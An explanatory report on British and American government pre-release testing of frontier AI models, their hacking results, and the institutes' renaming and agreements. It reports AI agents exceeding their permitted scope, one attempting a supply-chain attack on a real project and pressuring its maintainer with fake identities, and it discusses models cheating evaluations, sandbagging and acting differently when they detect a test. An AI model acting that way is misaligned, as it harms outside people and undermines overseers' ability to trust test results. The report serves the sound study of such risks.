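By 2026 the best models could solve most of these challenges. AISI extended its suite to 95 hacking tasks in four tiers of difficulty, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. No model could complete an expert-level task before April 2025. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on April 7, 2026, succeeded at such tasks 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

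A capture-the-flag challenge tests one or two skills in isolation, but a real attack on a company involves dozens of steps on many machines. AISI therefore built simulated networks called cyber ranges. In The Last Ones, the 32-step attack that GPT-5.5 also faced before its release, the model starts with a foothold in the network and has to get from scouting out the machines to taking over the whole company. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in three of its ten attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. The next best, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

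AISI also changed how it compares models with people. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, it used time horizons, which measure the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with a given reliability. AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take a human expert 16 minutes. In November 2025 it had calculated that the 80% time horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had lowered its estimate of the doubling time to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend too.

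These numbers are less certain than they look, because AISI had timed experts on only a little over a third of the tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. Only six tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. AISI also limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes, because without this limit the models succeeded too often for it to calculate a horizon. On the ranges it allowed up to 100 million tokens, and the strongest models were still improving when they reached the limit. A test with a low token limit can therefore miss an ability that an attacker willing to use more tokens would find.

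Test results depend on the version of the model as much as on the budget. Between April and May, AISI received a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, a version saved later in its development. It finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower, a second range that involves industrial equipment, in three of ten. The April version had failed Cooling Tower. AISI concluded that its estimates can change noticeably with later iterations of the same model. This complicates pre-deployment testing because the developer may keep improving a model after the testers have finished with it.

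### How much can ten attempts tell?

The newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, and the April version finished it in three. This doesn't establish that the newer version was twice as good, because ten attempts give only a rough estimate of a model's underlying success rate, which is the share of attempts it would finish if AISI could repeat the test forever.

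The Wilson interval is a standard way to put a range around such an estimate. For a success share *p* in *n* attempts, the 95% interval is

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96.

For three successes in ten, this gives (0.300 + 0.192 ± 0.343) / 1.384, or about 11% to 60%. For six in ten, it gives (0.600 + 0.192 ± 0.359) / 1.384, or about 31% to 83%. Any success rate between 31% and 60% is therefore compatible with both results.

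Overlapping intervals don't prove that the two versions were equally good. But if they were, nine successes in 20 attempts would split at least as unevenly as three and six about 37% of the time, so luck could easily explain the gap. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true success rates of 30% and 60%, AISI would need about 40 attempts on each version. Each attempt can use up to 100 million tokens, so this one comparison could require a lot of computing.

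AISI was probably still right that the newer version was stronger, because that version also finished a range that its predecessor had failed to finish. The results for GPT-5.5 deserve more caution. OpenAI's system card reported one success in ten attempts on The Last Ones, Digital Watch gave AISI's first figure as two in ten, and by May AISI's figure was three in ten. These figures are a weak basis for ranking GPT-5.5 against the April version of Mythos Preview, because one or two lucky runs could change the order.

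### What a test can establish

A model that breaks into a simulated network has shown that it can do at least that much, which *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) calls a lower bound. One success in ten attempts is enough to establish this, so AISI's small samples are less of a problem than they might seem. A government can learn that a model can take over a poorly defended company network without knowing whether it succeeds 30% or 60% of the time.

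A model's failure proves much less than its success. If a model fails all ten attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as 28% by the same Wilson formula, and an attacker can try more than ten times. The testers may also have used a clumsy prompt, too small a budget or an early version of the model. Sometimes the model fails for a reason unrelated to the skill being tested. The April version of Mythos Preview failed at Cooling Tower because it got stuck on the ordinary office computers, so AISI learned little about whether it could attack industrial equipment.

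Even a clear success in the laboratory doesn't show how a model would perform outside it. AISI's two ranges had no human defenders or defensive software, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once inside, but could not say whether it could do the same to a well-defended one. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* discusses a related argument from sceptics, who point out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking tests and that no catastrophe followed GPT-5.5's launch. They have a point, but the absence of a catastrophe is weak evidence about the model's skill, because GPT-5.5 came with safeguards and serious attackers don't usually announce which tools they used.

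The tests are still useful to defenders. In July 2026 AISI found that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were four to seven months behind the leading closed models at hacking. So when AISI finds a new ability in an unreleased model, companies have perhaps half a year before attackers can get a similar one without enforceable safeguards. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI increasingly sees hacking skills as a by-product of general progress in programming and working independently. If that is right, a developer can't prevent them just by not training its model to hack.

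To call a model safe, a government would need to test its safeguards and know who will have access to it, how people will use it and how it behaves when nobody is checking.

### Models that recognise a test

The last of those questions has become harder to answer because models can sometimes tell a test from real use, which researchers call evaluation awareness. A model that suspects a test might behave better than it otherwise would. It might also hide a skill by failing on purpose, known as sandbagging. AISI has compared ten methods of detecting sandbagging in experiments.

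It is difficult to hide from a model that it is being tested. In April 2026, UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* described an experiment with OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, in a closed-off environment on the institute's research platform. Although the researchers had tried to remove identifying clues, the agent worked out the institute's name and a human operator's identity, and pieced together a timeline of some of their research. An agent that can learn it is inside a government testing body has good reason to suspect that it is being tested.

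Cheating, by contrast, raises scores. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking ability. A model that reaches the answer by a route the testers didn't intend may get credit for a skill it doesn't have. It has also shown some ingenuity and a disregard for the rules, which the testers would want to know about too. They can usually detect cheating only by reading the record of what the model did, which takes a lot of work when an attempt runs to millions of tokens.

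Developers face the same problem in their own tests. In its system card for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI acknowledged that evaluation awareness limits what it can conclude from its alignment results, which measure how reliably a model does what people want and stays within the limits they set. A model that scores well may respect those limits only when it thinks it is being tested.

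### The incident of July 2026

Between July 25 and 28, 2026, AI agents in a routine AISI hacking evaluation began acting against real people and organisations on the internet. AISI had given the agents live internet access so they could download tools as a human attacker would. It had also switched off the classifiers that normally detect and block hacking requests.

According to Lagonsin (2026), in *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions*, AISI reviewed 122 attempts by seven models to break into three connected simulated environments and retrieve a flag. It found 19 actions outside the permitted limits, spread over ten attempts, or about one attempt in twelve. Two of the 19 involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, by OpenAI's account, and the rest involved models from another lab.

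Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 caused the most serious case. It tried to solve the challenge with a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that the target depends on. The agent opened an account on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. Dunton (2026) reported in *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* that it also created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer. The attempts failed. AISI knew of no real-world harm, according to its technical paper, as quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog.

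The testers had told the model to attack networks, removed its filters and connected it to the internet. Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried* points out that models in such tests don't necessarily go rogue by themselves. But the instructions named the networks that the agents could attack and listed several systems that were off limits, and nobody had asked for fake identities. AISI could not be certain when the agent understood that its actions were real, or how far it believed that it was in a fictional scenario. Both possibilities are worrying, because either the model knowingly deceived a stranger to win a game, or it mistook real actions for fictional ones and could make the same mistake in a workplace.

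AISI paused its riskiest tests after the incident. On September 28 it published an evaluation of the same kind of behaviour in simulation. It found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models.

OpenAI's system card, by contrast, reports that Astra was better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of OpenAI's own coding tasks, Astra also received about half as many flags for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour. AISI's and OpenAI's findings can both be true, since ordinary programming gives a model far fewer reasons to attack anything than a hacking exercise does. OpenAI's result is probably more relevant to a customer who uses Astra to write software. But a government worried about people using the model to attack a target learned something from AISI that was missing from OpenAI's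 figures.

By October 1 AISI had resumed the tests it had paused. That day it described the security changes it had made to its testing environment and the work it still had to do.

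## Did the agreements survive new governments and new names?

As far as outsiders can tell, the agreements survived. Between January 2025 and December 2026 both institutes changed their names, directors and the range of subjects they study, but there is no public record of a developer or government cancelling an access agreement. The American agreements got new terms, which neither side has published.

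### Britain drops "safety"

Peter Kyle, the technology secretary in Keir Starmer's Labour government, renamed Britain's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, keeping the initials AISI, in a speech at the Munich Security Conference on February 14, 2025. Under its new remit, set out in the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, AISI would study how AI could help people make chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyber attacks, and commit crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. It would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle also gave it a criminal misuse team, which would work with the Home Office, and a partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory.

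In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle argued that the change matched what most people would expect of such an institute. He said its staff were scientists and that deciding what counts as bias was not their job. He also made the economic argument that businesses will only use AI if they can trust it. Ten days later, he told Parliament that the new name better reflected the priorities the team had "always focused on", in a statement reprinted in Parallel Parliament's *Monday 24th February 2025* (2025).

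That was wrong about what the institute had set out to do, but roughly right about its tests of unreleased models. When Rishi Sunak set it up in 2023, he said it would explore risks ranging from bias and misinformation to the most extreme ones, according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. But the results that the two institutes published from their joint tests in 2024 were about biology, hacking, software and safeguards, not bias.

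Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI's effects on society, told The Independent that he was "deeply concerned" about the explicit removal of bias from the government testers' remit. He cited scandals over biased AI in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, and warned that neglecting such harms could turn the public against AI. The best-known Australian and Dutch cases, over welfare debts and childcare benefits, involved fairly simple government software that testers of frontier models would not have examined. His concern applies more to future cases, because officials and employers now use general-purpose models for some of the same work.

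Kyle (2025) answered in a letter to the chair of the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that other parts of his department would deal with bias. He named the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports the development of ways to reduce discrimination by AI, and the department's work on AI assurance. He did not say that either would have access to a frontier model before its release.

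Other critics objected to the institute's new focus. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* (2025) took the defence partnership as a sign that the government was turning to military uses of frontier AI, and warned that such systems have security weaknesses. The new name was also easy to read as a gesture to the Trump administration, because in the same week Britain had joined the United States in refusing to sign an international declaration on AI at a summit in Paris.

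Kyle kept one subject that people usually associate with "safety", the possibility that humans lose control of an AI system. He called that outcome catastrophic and said AISI's researchers wanted to understand how AI could undermine human control. The institute also kept some of its work on society, and in June 2026 it still listed research on how AI could influence people's views and how society could become more resilient as AI spreads.

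The access agreements appear to have survived the renaming intact. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in the government's press release that his company would continue to work closely with the institute on evaluating models. Kyle reassured the other developers that testing was "not a barrier to market access". He also told the institute to take a leading role in testing models from any country, open or closed. A few weeks earlier, DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had startled investors with a cheap and capable model. Anyone could download it, so AISI didn't need an agreement to test it. Kyle said Britain would share the results of such tests with its allies but could not discuss them in public.

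### New directors and a new department

AISI's founding director, Oliver Ilott, left in autumn 2025 for a more senior post in the technology department. Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, replaced him as interim director. The appointment seemed to cement the focus on national security, according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*. Beaumont returned to GCHQ in August 2026. His successor, Henry de Zoete, is a technology entrepreneur and government adviser who played a key role in setting up the institute, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026).

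In July 2026, Andy Burnham became Britain's third prime minister since AISI's founding. He gave the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, a seat in the cabinet and broke up the technology department. According to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, responsibility for AISI moved to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister. The Institute for Government, a think tank, warned that moving the technology department's responsibilities would create uncertainty and a loss of focus.

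The move may have helped the institute. Its warnings can now more directly reach the prime minister, who can call the head of a lab or propose a law. But scientists who work close to a prime minister may find it harder to publish awkward findings.

AISI also kept its funding and its access to models. It had a budget of £66 million a year in June 2026, and in October the government announced another £120 million for it, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. In April 2026 Anthropic gave AISI Claude Mythos Preview, which the company was withholding from the public because of its hacking ability. No other government body outside the United States received the model for safety testing, according to a New York Times report that The Indian Express republished as *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*.

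### Washington's months of limbo

The American institute had a much harder year. On January 20, 2025, President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in an order that cancelled 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda. Three days later he told officials to review everything done under the revoked order and to suspend or undo anything that hindered his new policy of extending American dominance in AI.

Revoking Biden's order ended the developers' reporting duty but not the agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, which didn't depend on the order. The companies had signed them with the institute, which the Commerce Department had set up inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency that develops measurements and technical standards. But no law protected the institute, so the Commerce secretary could have closed it at any time.

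For several months in 2025, the future of the US AI Safety Institute looked uncertain. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February. News reports said that the US delegation to the Paris summit would not include the institute's staff, and Vice President JD Vance told the summit that nobody would win the future of AI by "hand-wringing about safety". Later that month the press reported that NIST might dismiss up to 500 probationary employees, which threatened the year-old institute because many of its staff were recent hires. In March, Wired reported that NIST had removed "AI safety" and "AI fairness" from its instructions for outside researchers who worked with the institute, and had asked them to prioritise reducing "ideological bias".

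The testing continued regardless. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and reported in its system card that the American and British institutes had both tested the model before its release.

On June 3, 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. In the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators. The institute, however, had never had the power to regulate anyone. It tested models that companies volunteered and wrote guidelines they did not have to follow.

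Lutnick's list of tasks for the new center was milder than his rhetoric. CAISI would establish voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that could threaten national security. It would focus on "demonstrable risks", such as hacking and biological and chemical weapons. It would also compare American models with those of adversaries and check the foreign ones for backdoors, which are hidden ways into a system.

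### What the AI Action Plan added

Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 gave CAISI more to do. The center was to evaluate frontier models for national security risks in partnership with their developers, which gave the access agreements a place in the new president's policy. It was also to help other agencies build and maintain their own tests, and to work with the Pentagon's research agency on making AI systems easier to understand and control. The plan called for recruiting leading AI researchers to several agencies, including CAISI.

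The plan treated speech and bias differently depending on where a model came from. It called for NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its widely used guide to managing AI risks, and for CAISI to check whether Chinese models repeat the Communist Party's talking points or censor their answers. CAISI checked DeepSeek's models in September 2025 and reported that they echoed misleading party narratives four times as often as the American models in the comparison. This work was useful, and the same methods could also show whether an American model slants its answers, but the plan did not call for that test.

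America's aims abroad changed just as much. In May 2024 Lutnick's predecessor, Gina Raimondo, announced plans for a global network of AI safety institutes (US Department of Commerce, *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety*). Lutnick instead asked the center to help protect American companies from foreign regulation.

| | Before the renaming | After the renaming |
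|---|---|---|
| **UK: risks in scope** | From bias and misinformation to the most extreme risks | Weapons, hacking, crime and loss of human control; no focus on bias or freedom of speech |
| **UK: main partners** | AI companies and other safety institutes | The same, with closer ties to the Home Office and defence scientists |
| **US: risks in scope** | AI safety in general, including national security | "Demonstrable risks", such as hacking and biological and chemical weapons |
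| **US: foreign models** | No prominent role | Compare them with American models; look for backdoors, propaganda and censorship |
| **US: aims abroad** | Build a network of safety institutes | Oppose "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology |
| **Both: access to models** | Voluntary | Voluntary |

### The agreements of May 2026

On May 5, 2026, the center announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. It had previously announced such agreements only with OpenAI and Anthropic. Google DeepMind had already been giving models to the British for more than two years.

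Under the agreements described in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI can evaluate the companies' models before public release, assess them again afterward, and do joint research with the developers. By the time of the announcement, it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased.

NIST says developers "frequently" give the center versions of their models with reduced or removed safeguards, but that does not establish whether the agreements require them to.

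The agreements also allow testing in classified settings. An official checking whether a model gives correct advice on building a nuclear weapon could reveal a secret by typing the right question into a company's ordinary servers, or by grading the answer there. The official therefore needs the model on a secure government system, or at least company staff with security clearances. But outsiders can't check the results of a classified test, and a developer's own safety team may not be allowed to see all of them.

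Lutnick's 2025 statement put the center in charge of unclassified evaluations only, so other agencies presumably lead the classified ones. NIST says that evaluators from across the government may take part in tests and that they regularly give feedback through the TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security) Taskforce, a group of officials who specialise in the national security risks of AI. The Biden administration set up the taskforce in November 2024, with members from the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, among others, and it kept its name after the change of president.

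This arrangement makes good use of scarce expertise, since the Department of Energy has many nuclear weapons designers and a small center can't employ its own. It also means that people from agencies that want to use AI as well as test it may see a company's unreleased model. The announcement gives no details of what limits, if any, the agreements put on this access.

NIST adds that the new agreements build on earlier partnerships, which the center had renegotiated to fit Lutnick's directives and the AI Action Plan. It does not name those partnerships, but they must include the ones with OpenAI and Anthropic. The center had announced no others with frontier developers, and the spokesperson who told Axios about "updated MOUs" that month was referring to those two.

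How the agreements changed is mostly guesswork. The center's 2026 description of them includes classified testing and the participation of other agencies, neither of which was in the August 2024 announcement. Both fit the Action Plan, so the renegotiation may have added them, although the center could already have been doing both informally. The 2024 announcement also said that the American institute would work closely with AISI on feedback to the companies, while the 2026 announcement doesn't mention the British. This could be an oversight, since the two governments had committed in September 2025 to "advancing the partnership" between their institutes, according to Transformer.

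The agreements seem to have remained voluntary after the renegotiation. NIST says they support "voluntary product improvements", and its announcement includes no minimum testing time or duty to delay a launch. NIST also says the drafters left enough flexibility to respond to rapid advances in AI. That flexibility is sensible when a test can become too easy within months, but it also makes it harder to tell when a company has broken its promises.

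The new round helped the center because the president's own officials had negotiated the terms with five leading developers. Although he had campaigned against Biden's AI policy, it would be harder for him to dismiss these agreements as a leftover from the last administration. Meta and Amazon, which had both signed the Seoul commitments, were not part of the May announcement.

### Three directors in four months

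The center announced these agreements during a change of leadership. In April 2026 the administration appointed Collin Burns, an AI researcher, as director and removed him within a week. The White House had realised that he used to work for Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration, according to a Washington Post report summarised in MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*.

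It is reasonable to be careful about such appointments, since a director might go easy on an old employer or be too hard on its rivals. But most people who understand frontier models well have worked for a company that makes them, so a government that excludes them all will have few candidates left. Britain appoints such people. AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, used to lead the governance team at OpenAI, and its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, also came from the labs. A government that excludes only people from a company it is quarrelling with isn't really applying a rule about conflicts of interest.

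Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official, replaced Burns and resigned in July after three months. The Commerce Department gave no reason. An official said everyone had understood from the start that the appointment was interim (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, then became acting head while he looked for a permanent one. In November the center still had no permanent leader, the Associated Press reported, and by then the administration had arranged for some of its officials to report to the White House.

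None of this appears to have ended an agreement. When Raman took over, the Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* (2026) still listed Anthropic among the companies that worked with the center, along with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. In June the Commerce Department had temporarily restricted exports of Anthropic's models while relying on the company's goodwill to test them.

The turnover probably did more harm to the parts of the job that a memorandum can't cover. A director has to persuade a developer to hand over a model a week earlier, or to lend the testers an engineer when something breaks. That takes trust, which is hard to build in three months, let alone one week. The center's budget was also small for testing five companies' models, carrying out the Action Plan and keeping up with Chinese developers.

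### From "artificial" to "super"

The American center got its third name for reasons unrelated to testing. On September 29, 2026, Trump signed an order telling federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". He thought "artificial" made the technology "sound fake", according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*. NIST had retitled its AI web page by the next day. Within two weeks the press was calling the center the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

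Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a system that far exceeds human abilities in almost everything. The order uses it for everything that American law already counts as AI, which is broad enough to include a spam filter. A statement that the center tests "SI systems" therefore doesn't mean that it tests only the most powerful ones.

The order didn't change the agreements. Agencies do not have to alter earlier contracts or other historical documents, according to the text printed in the Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*. The center's mandate hardly changed either. In November 2026, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* repeated Lutnick's 2025 list of tasks almost word for word, replacing "AI" with "SI". The list still included voluntary agreements with developers and a focus on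 demonstrable risks.

### Did the new mandates narrow the tests?

People disagreed about the American center's mandate from the beginning. MacKenzie, writing for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". Carvao (2025), of the Harvard Kennedy School, thought the emphasis had moved from safety to secure innovation. He also found Lutnick's language somewhat contradictory, because Lutnick promised both to uphold national security standards and to stop them from limiting innovators.

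MacKenzie's reading fits the tests themselves better. Hacking and biology were prominent both in the joint tests of 2024 and in the tests of GPT-5.5 in 2026. The interest in national security also predated the Trump administration. The American institute's last draft guidelines under Biden already covered the use of AI to make biological weapons, as *US removes ‘safety’ from AI Safety Institute* pointed out. A developer tested under both presidents would probably have noticed the new name more than any change in the tests.

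The case for Carvao's reading rests on tests the institutes might have run later under their old mandates, such as tests for bias. Neither institute had published a pre-deployment test for bias, so the new mandates ended a plan rather than an existing check. That is still a loss, because a government with early access to a model could learn how it treats different groups before millions of people depend on it.

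The more serious gap concerns models that escape human control. Kyle kept this subject in the British mandate, but Lutnick's list omits it, and he told the center to look for "covert, malicious behavior" only in adversaries' systems. The words "such as" before the examples of demonstrable risks allow the center to study others, and it has published research on AI agents that cheat in evaluations, so its staff have evidently not ignored the problem. But "demonstrable" is an awkward test for this kind of risk, because someone usually has to look for a dangerous behaviour before anyone can demonstrate it.

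By 2026 American models had actually shown the behaviour, as AISI found in simulated tests of GPT-6 Astra. The Associated Press reported in November that the American center had stopped publishing its research, so it is unclear whether the center ran a similar test.

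## Which developers had their models tested before release?

OpenAI and Anthropic have the best-documented records of giving both institutes their models before release. Google DeepMind began sharing models with Britain earlier than either, but in March 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Pro before AISI had received it. There is much less public evidence about Microsoft, xAI and Meta.

Neither institute publishes a full list of the models it has tested, so outsiders have to piece the record together from system cards, the institutes' reports and answers to journalists. The public knows when AISI received Gemini 2.5 Pro only because TIME asked Google. For Gemini 4 Argon, which Google announced in September 2026, the best evidence is a statement by Britain's AI minister in The Indian Express.

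### The public record

In this table, "not stated" means the source in the evidence column doesn't address the point, and a question mark means the point is unresolved. "Comparison scores" are an American model's results, which the US center published in a report on DeepSeek's models.

| Model | Release | UK institute | US center | Before or after release | Evidence | Government published results |
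|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | October 22, 2024 | Yes | Yes | Before | US AISI and UK AISI | Yes (joint) |
| o1 | December 5, 2024 | Yes | Yes | Before | US AISI and UK AISI | Yes (joint) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 25, 2025 | Yes | Not stated | After (UK) | Google's answer to TIME | ? |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | Yes | Yes | Before | Anthropic's system card | Comparison scores (US) |
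| Grok 4 | July 2025 | ? | ? | ? | No safety report at launch | ? |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Yes | Yes | Before | OpenAI's system card | Comparison scores (US) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | Yes | ? | Before (UK) | Google's launch announcement | ? |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Announced April 7, 2026 | Yes | ? | No general release | AISI's evaluation | Yes (UK) |
| Muse Spark | April 8, 2026 | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? |
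| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | Yes | Yes | Before | OpenAI's system card | Yes (UK) |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 3, 2026 | Yes | ? | Pre-release version (UK) | AISI's evaluation | Yes (UK) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 22, 2026 | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Announced September 30, 2026 | Yes | ? | Not stated | The Indian Express | ? |

A model may have been tested even if neither the developer nor an institute has said so. The developer may not want to reveal that it has shared an unannounced product, and the institute may keep quiet for national security reasons. Either institute can also test a model after release without telling anyone, by using it as a customer would. For months, Google would not tell reporters whether AISI had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, and a reader could easily have concluded, wrongly, that AISI never had the model.

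A "yes" can also cover very different amounts of testing. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do by themselves, spent three weeks on GPT-5, according to OpenAI's system card, but OpenAI gave no such figure for either government institute. "Before release" means only before customers get the model. METR looked for risks that could arise inside OpenAI, such as a model sabotaging research or copying itself to other computers. It noted that the best time to deal with any serious risk of this kind would already have passed by the time it got access.

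The developers' formal promises are easier to establish. All the arrangements in the next table are voluntary, and only the agreements in the last column specifically provide for a government to test a company's models before release.

| Developer | White House commitments, July 2023 | Bletchley statement, 2023 | Seoul commitments, 2024 | Agreement with the US center announced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
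| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | August 2024 |
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | August 2024 |
| Google / Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | Yes | May 2026 |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Yes | May 2026 |
| xAI | No | Yes | Yes | May 2026 |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | Yes | None by May 2026 |

### OpenAI

Politico reported that OpenAI was among the companies that had not given AISI early access by April 2024. OpenAI signed an agreement with the American institute that August, and both institutes had tested o1 by the end of the year.

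The o1 test also involved more of the US government than the agreement's announcement had suggested. US AISI and UK AISI write in their technical report that specialists from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect American networks, reviewed the records of the model's hacking attempts. Other agencies were therefore taking part under Biden, well before the center mentioned them in its 2026 description of the agreements.

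Both institutes tested GPT-5's skills in hacking, biology and chemistry, as well as its safeguards. OpenAI gave AISI prototypes of those safeguards and information that no customer would have, including the design of the system that monitors conversations, the policy on biological content and the monitoring models' step-by-step reasoning. An outside attacker would have to guess these details, so AISI could look for weak points much more efficiently. AISI had much deeper access than in its 2024 test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, when people worried that its access was shallow.

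The GPT-5 system card also helps to date the renegotiation of the American agreements. NIST announced in May 2026 that the center had renegotiated its earlier partnerships. But in August 2025 OpenAI was already describing a "newly signed, updated agreement" with the center, which covered evaluations before and after deployment. OpenAI therefore had new terms about nine months before NIST's announcement and two months after Lutnick gave the center its new instructions. The two sides may have revised the terms again before the announcement.

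OpenAI's record is weakest on which products need testing. The 2024 American agreement covers "major" new models, and the company has a lot of influence over what counts as major. Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, reported that OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1 in 2025, arguing that it was "not a frontier model" because the company's reasoning models did better on many benchmarks. OpenAI did publish a safety report for Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, but 22 days after the launch.

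By autumn 2026 the question had become harder to answer because a developer could release several variants of a model. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page listed a system card for GPT-6 Cyber and an addendum for GPT-6.1 Terra. OpenAI had also added an appendix to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) about "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. Officials can learn something about dots from a government test of Astra, but an agent that works around the clock can attempt things that a model in a short test can't. The two governments don't have the staff to test every variant, so sending them all would make little sense. Under a voluntary agreement, the developer mostly decides which variants matter.

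### Anthropic

Anthropic also started poorly with Claude 3, which AISI had no chance to test before release. Anthropic's record improved from June 2024, and the upgraded Sonnet that autumn was the first model the two institutes tested jointly.

Claude Mythos Preview is hard to classify as tested before or after release. Anthropic decided not to make it generally available because its capabilities had increased so much, and instead let a limited set of partners use it for defensive security work. It had no public launch, but giving partners access was a deployment in some sense, and AISI's results could still inform decisions about wider access. The New York Times reported that no other government body outside the United States had received the model for safety testing. This suggests that some American body had, but doesn't establish that it was the Commerce Department's center.

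The main exception to Anthropic's good record since mid-2024 is Claude Mythos 5.1, which it withheld from AISI in September 2026. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* describes this as the first time AISI had been left out of pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. Claude 3 was an earlier case, but in 2024 AISI was new and the two organizations were still working out how to do such tests. By 2026 they had been doing them for two years.

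It is less clear whether Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic launched three weeks after Mythos 5.1, was tested before release. In October the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that AISI was evaluating "the latest generation of models", but he named only Argon. He was confident that AISI would be able to test the newest models, but added that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

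### Google DeepMind and Gemini 2.5 Pro

The most public dispute over testing in 2025 was about Google, even though Google DeepMind had been ahead of its main rivals in giving AISI early access.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025, describing it as its most capable model yet, and within days made it available to all users of its free service. By then the company had published no model card, its term for a system card, so there was no public account of the safety tests.

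Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, reported that the lack of a report appeared to break three promises to publish such information: the White House commitments of July 2023, a voluntary code drawn up that autumn by the G7 group of rich countries, and the Seoul commitments of 2024. A Google spokesperson told them on April 2 that the company had tested the model before release and that a report was coming. The spokesperson did not answer when asked whether the British or American institute had tested it.

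The next day Tulsee Doshi, the head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that the report was missing because this was an "experimental" release. It was meant to collect feedback before the production launch, she said, and Google would publish a model card then. Google was offering the model to hundreds of millions of people, which is unusually many for a trial, though companies do need some way to try out unfinished products.

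The model card appeared 22 days after the release and had only a brief section on safety. On April 28 Google replaced it with a 17-page version with results from specific tests. Google concluded that the model showed "significant" improvements in areas such as hacking, but these were not yet dangerous. Google also mentioned "third-party external testers" without naming them, so readers still could not tell whether a government had tested the model.

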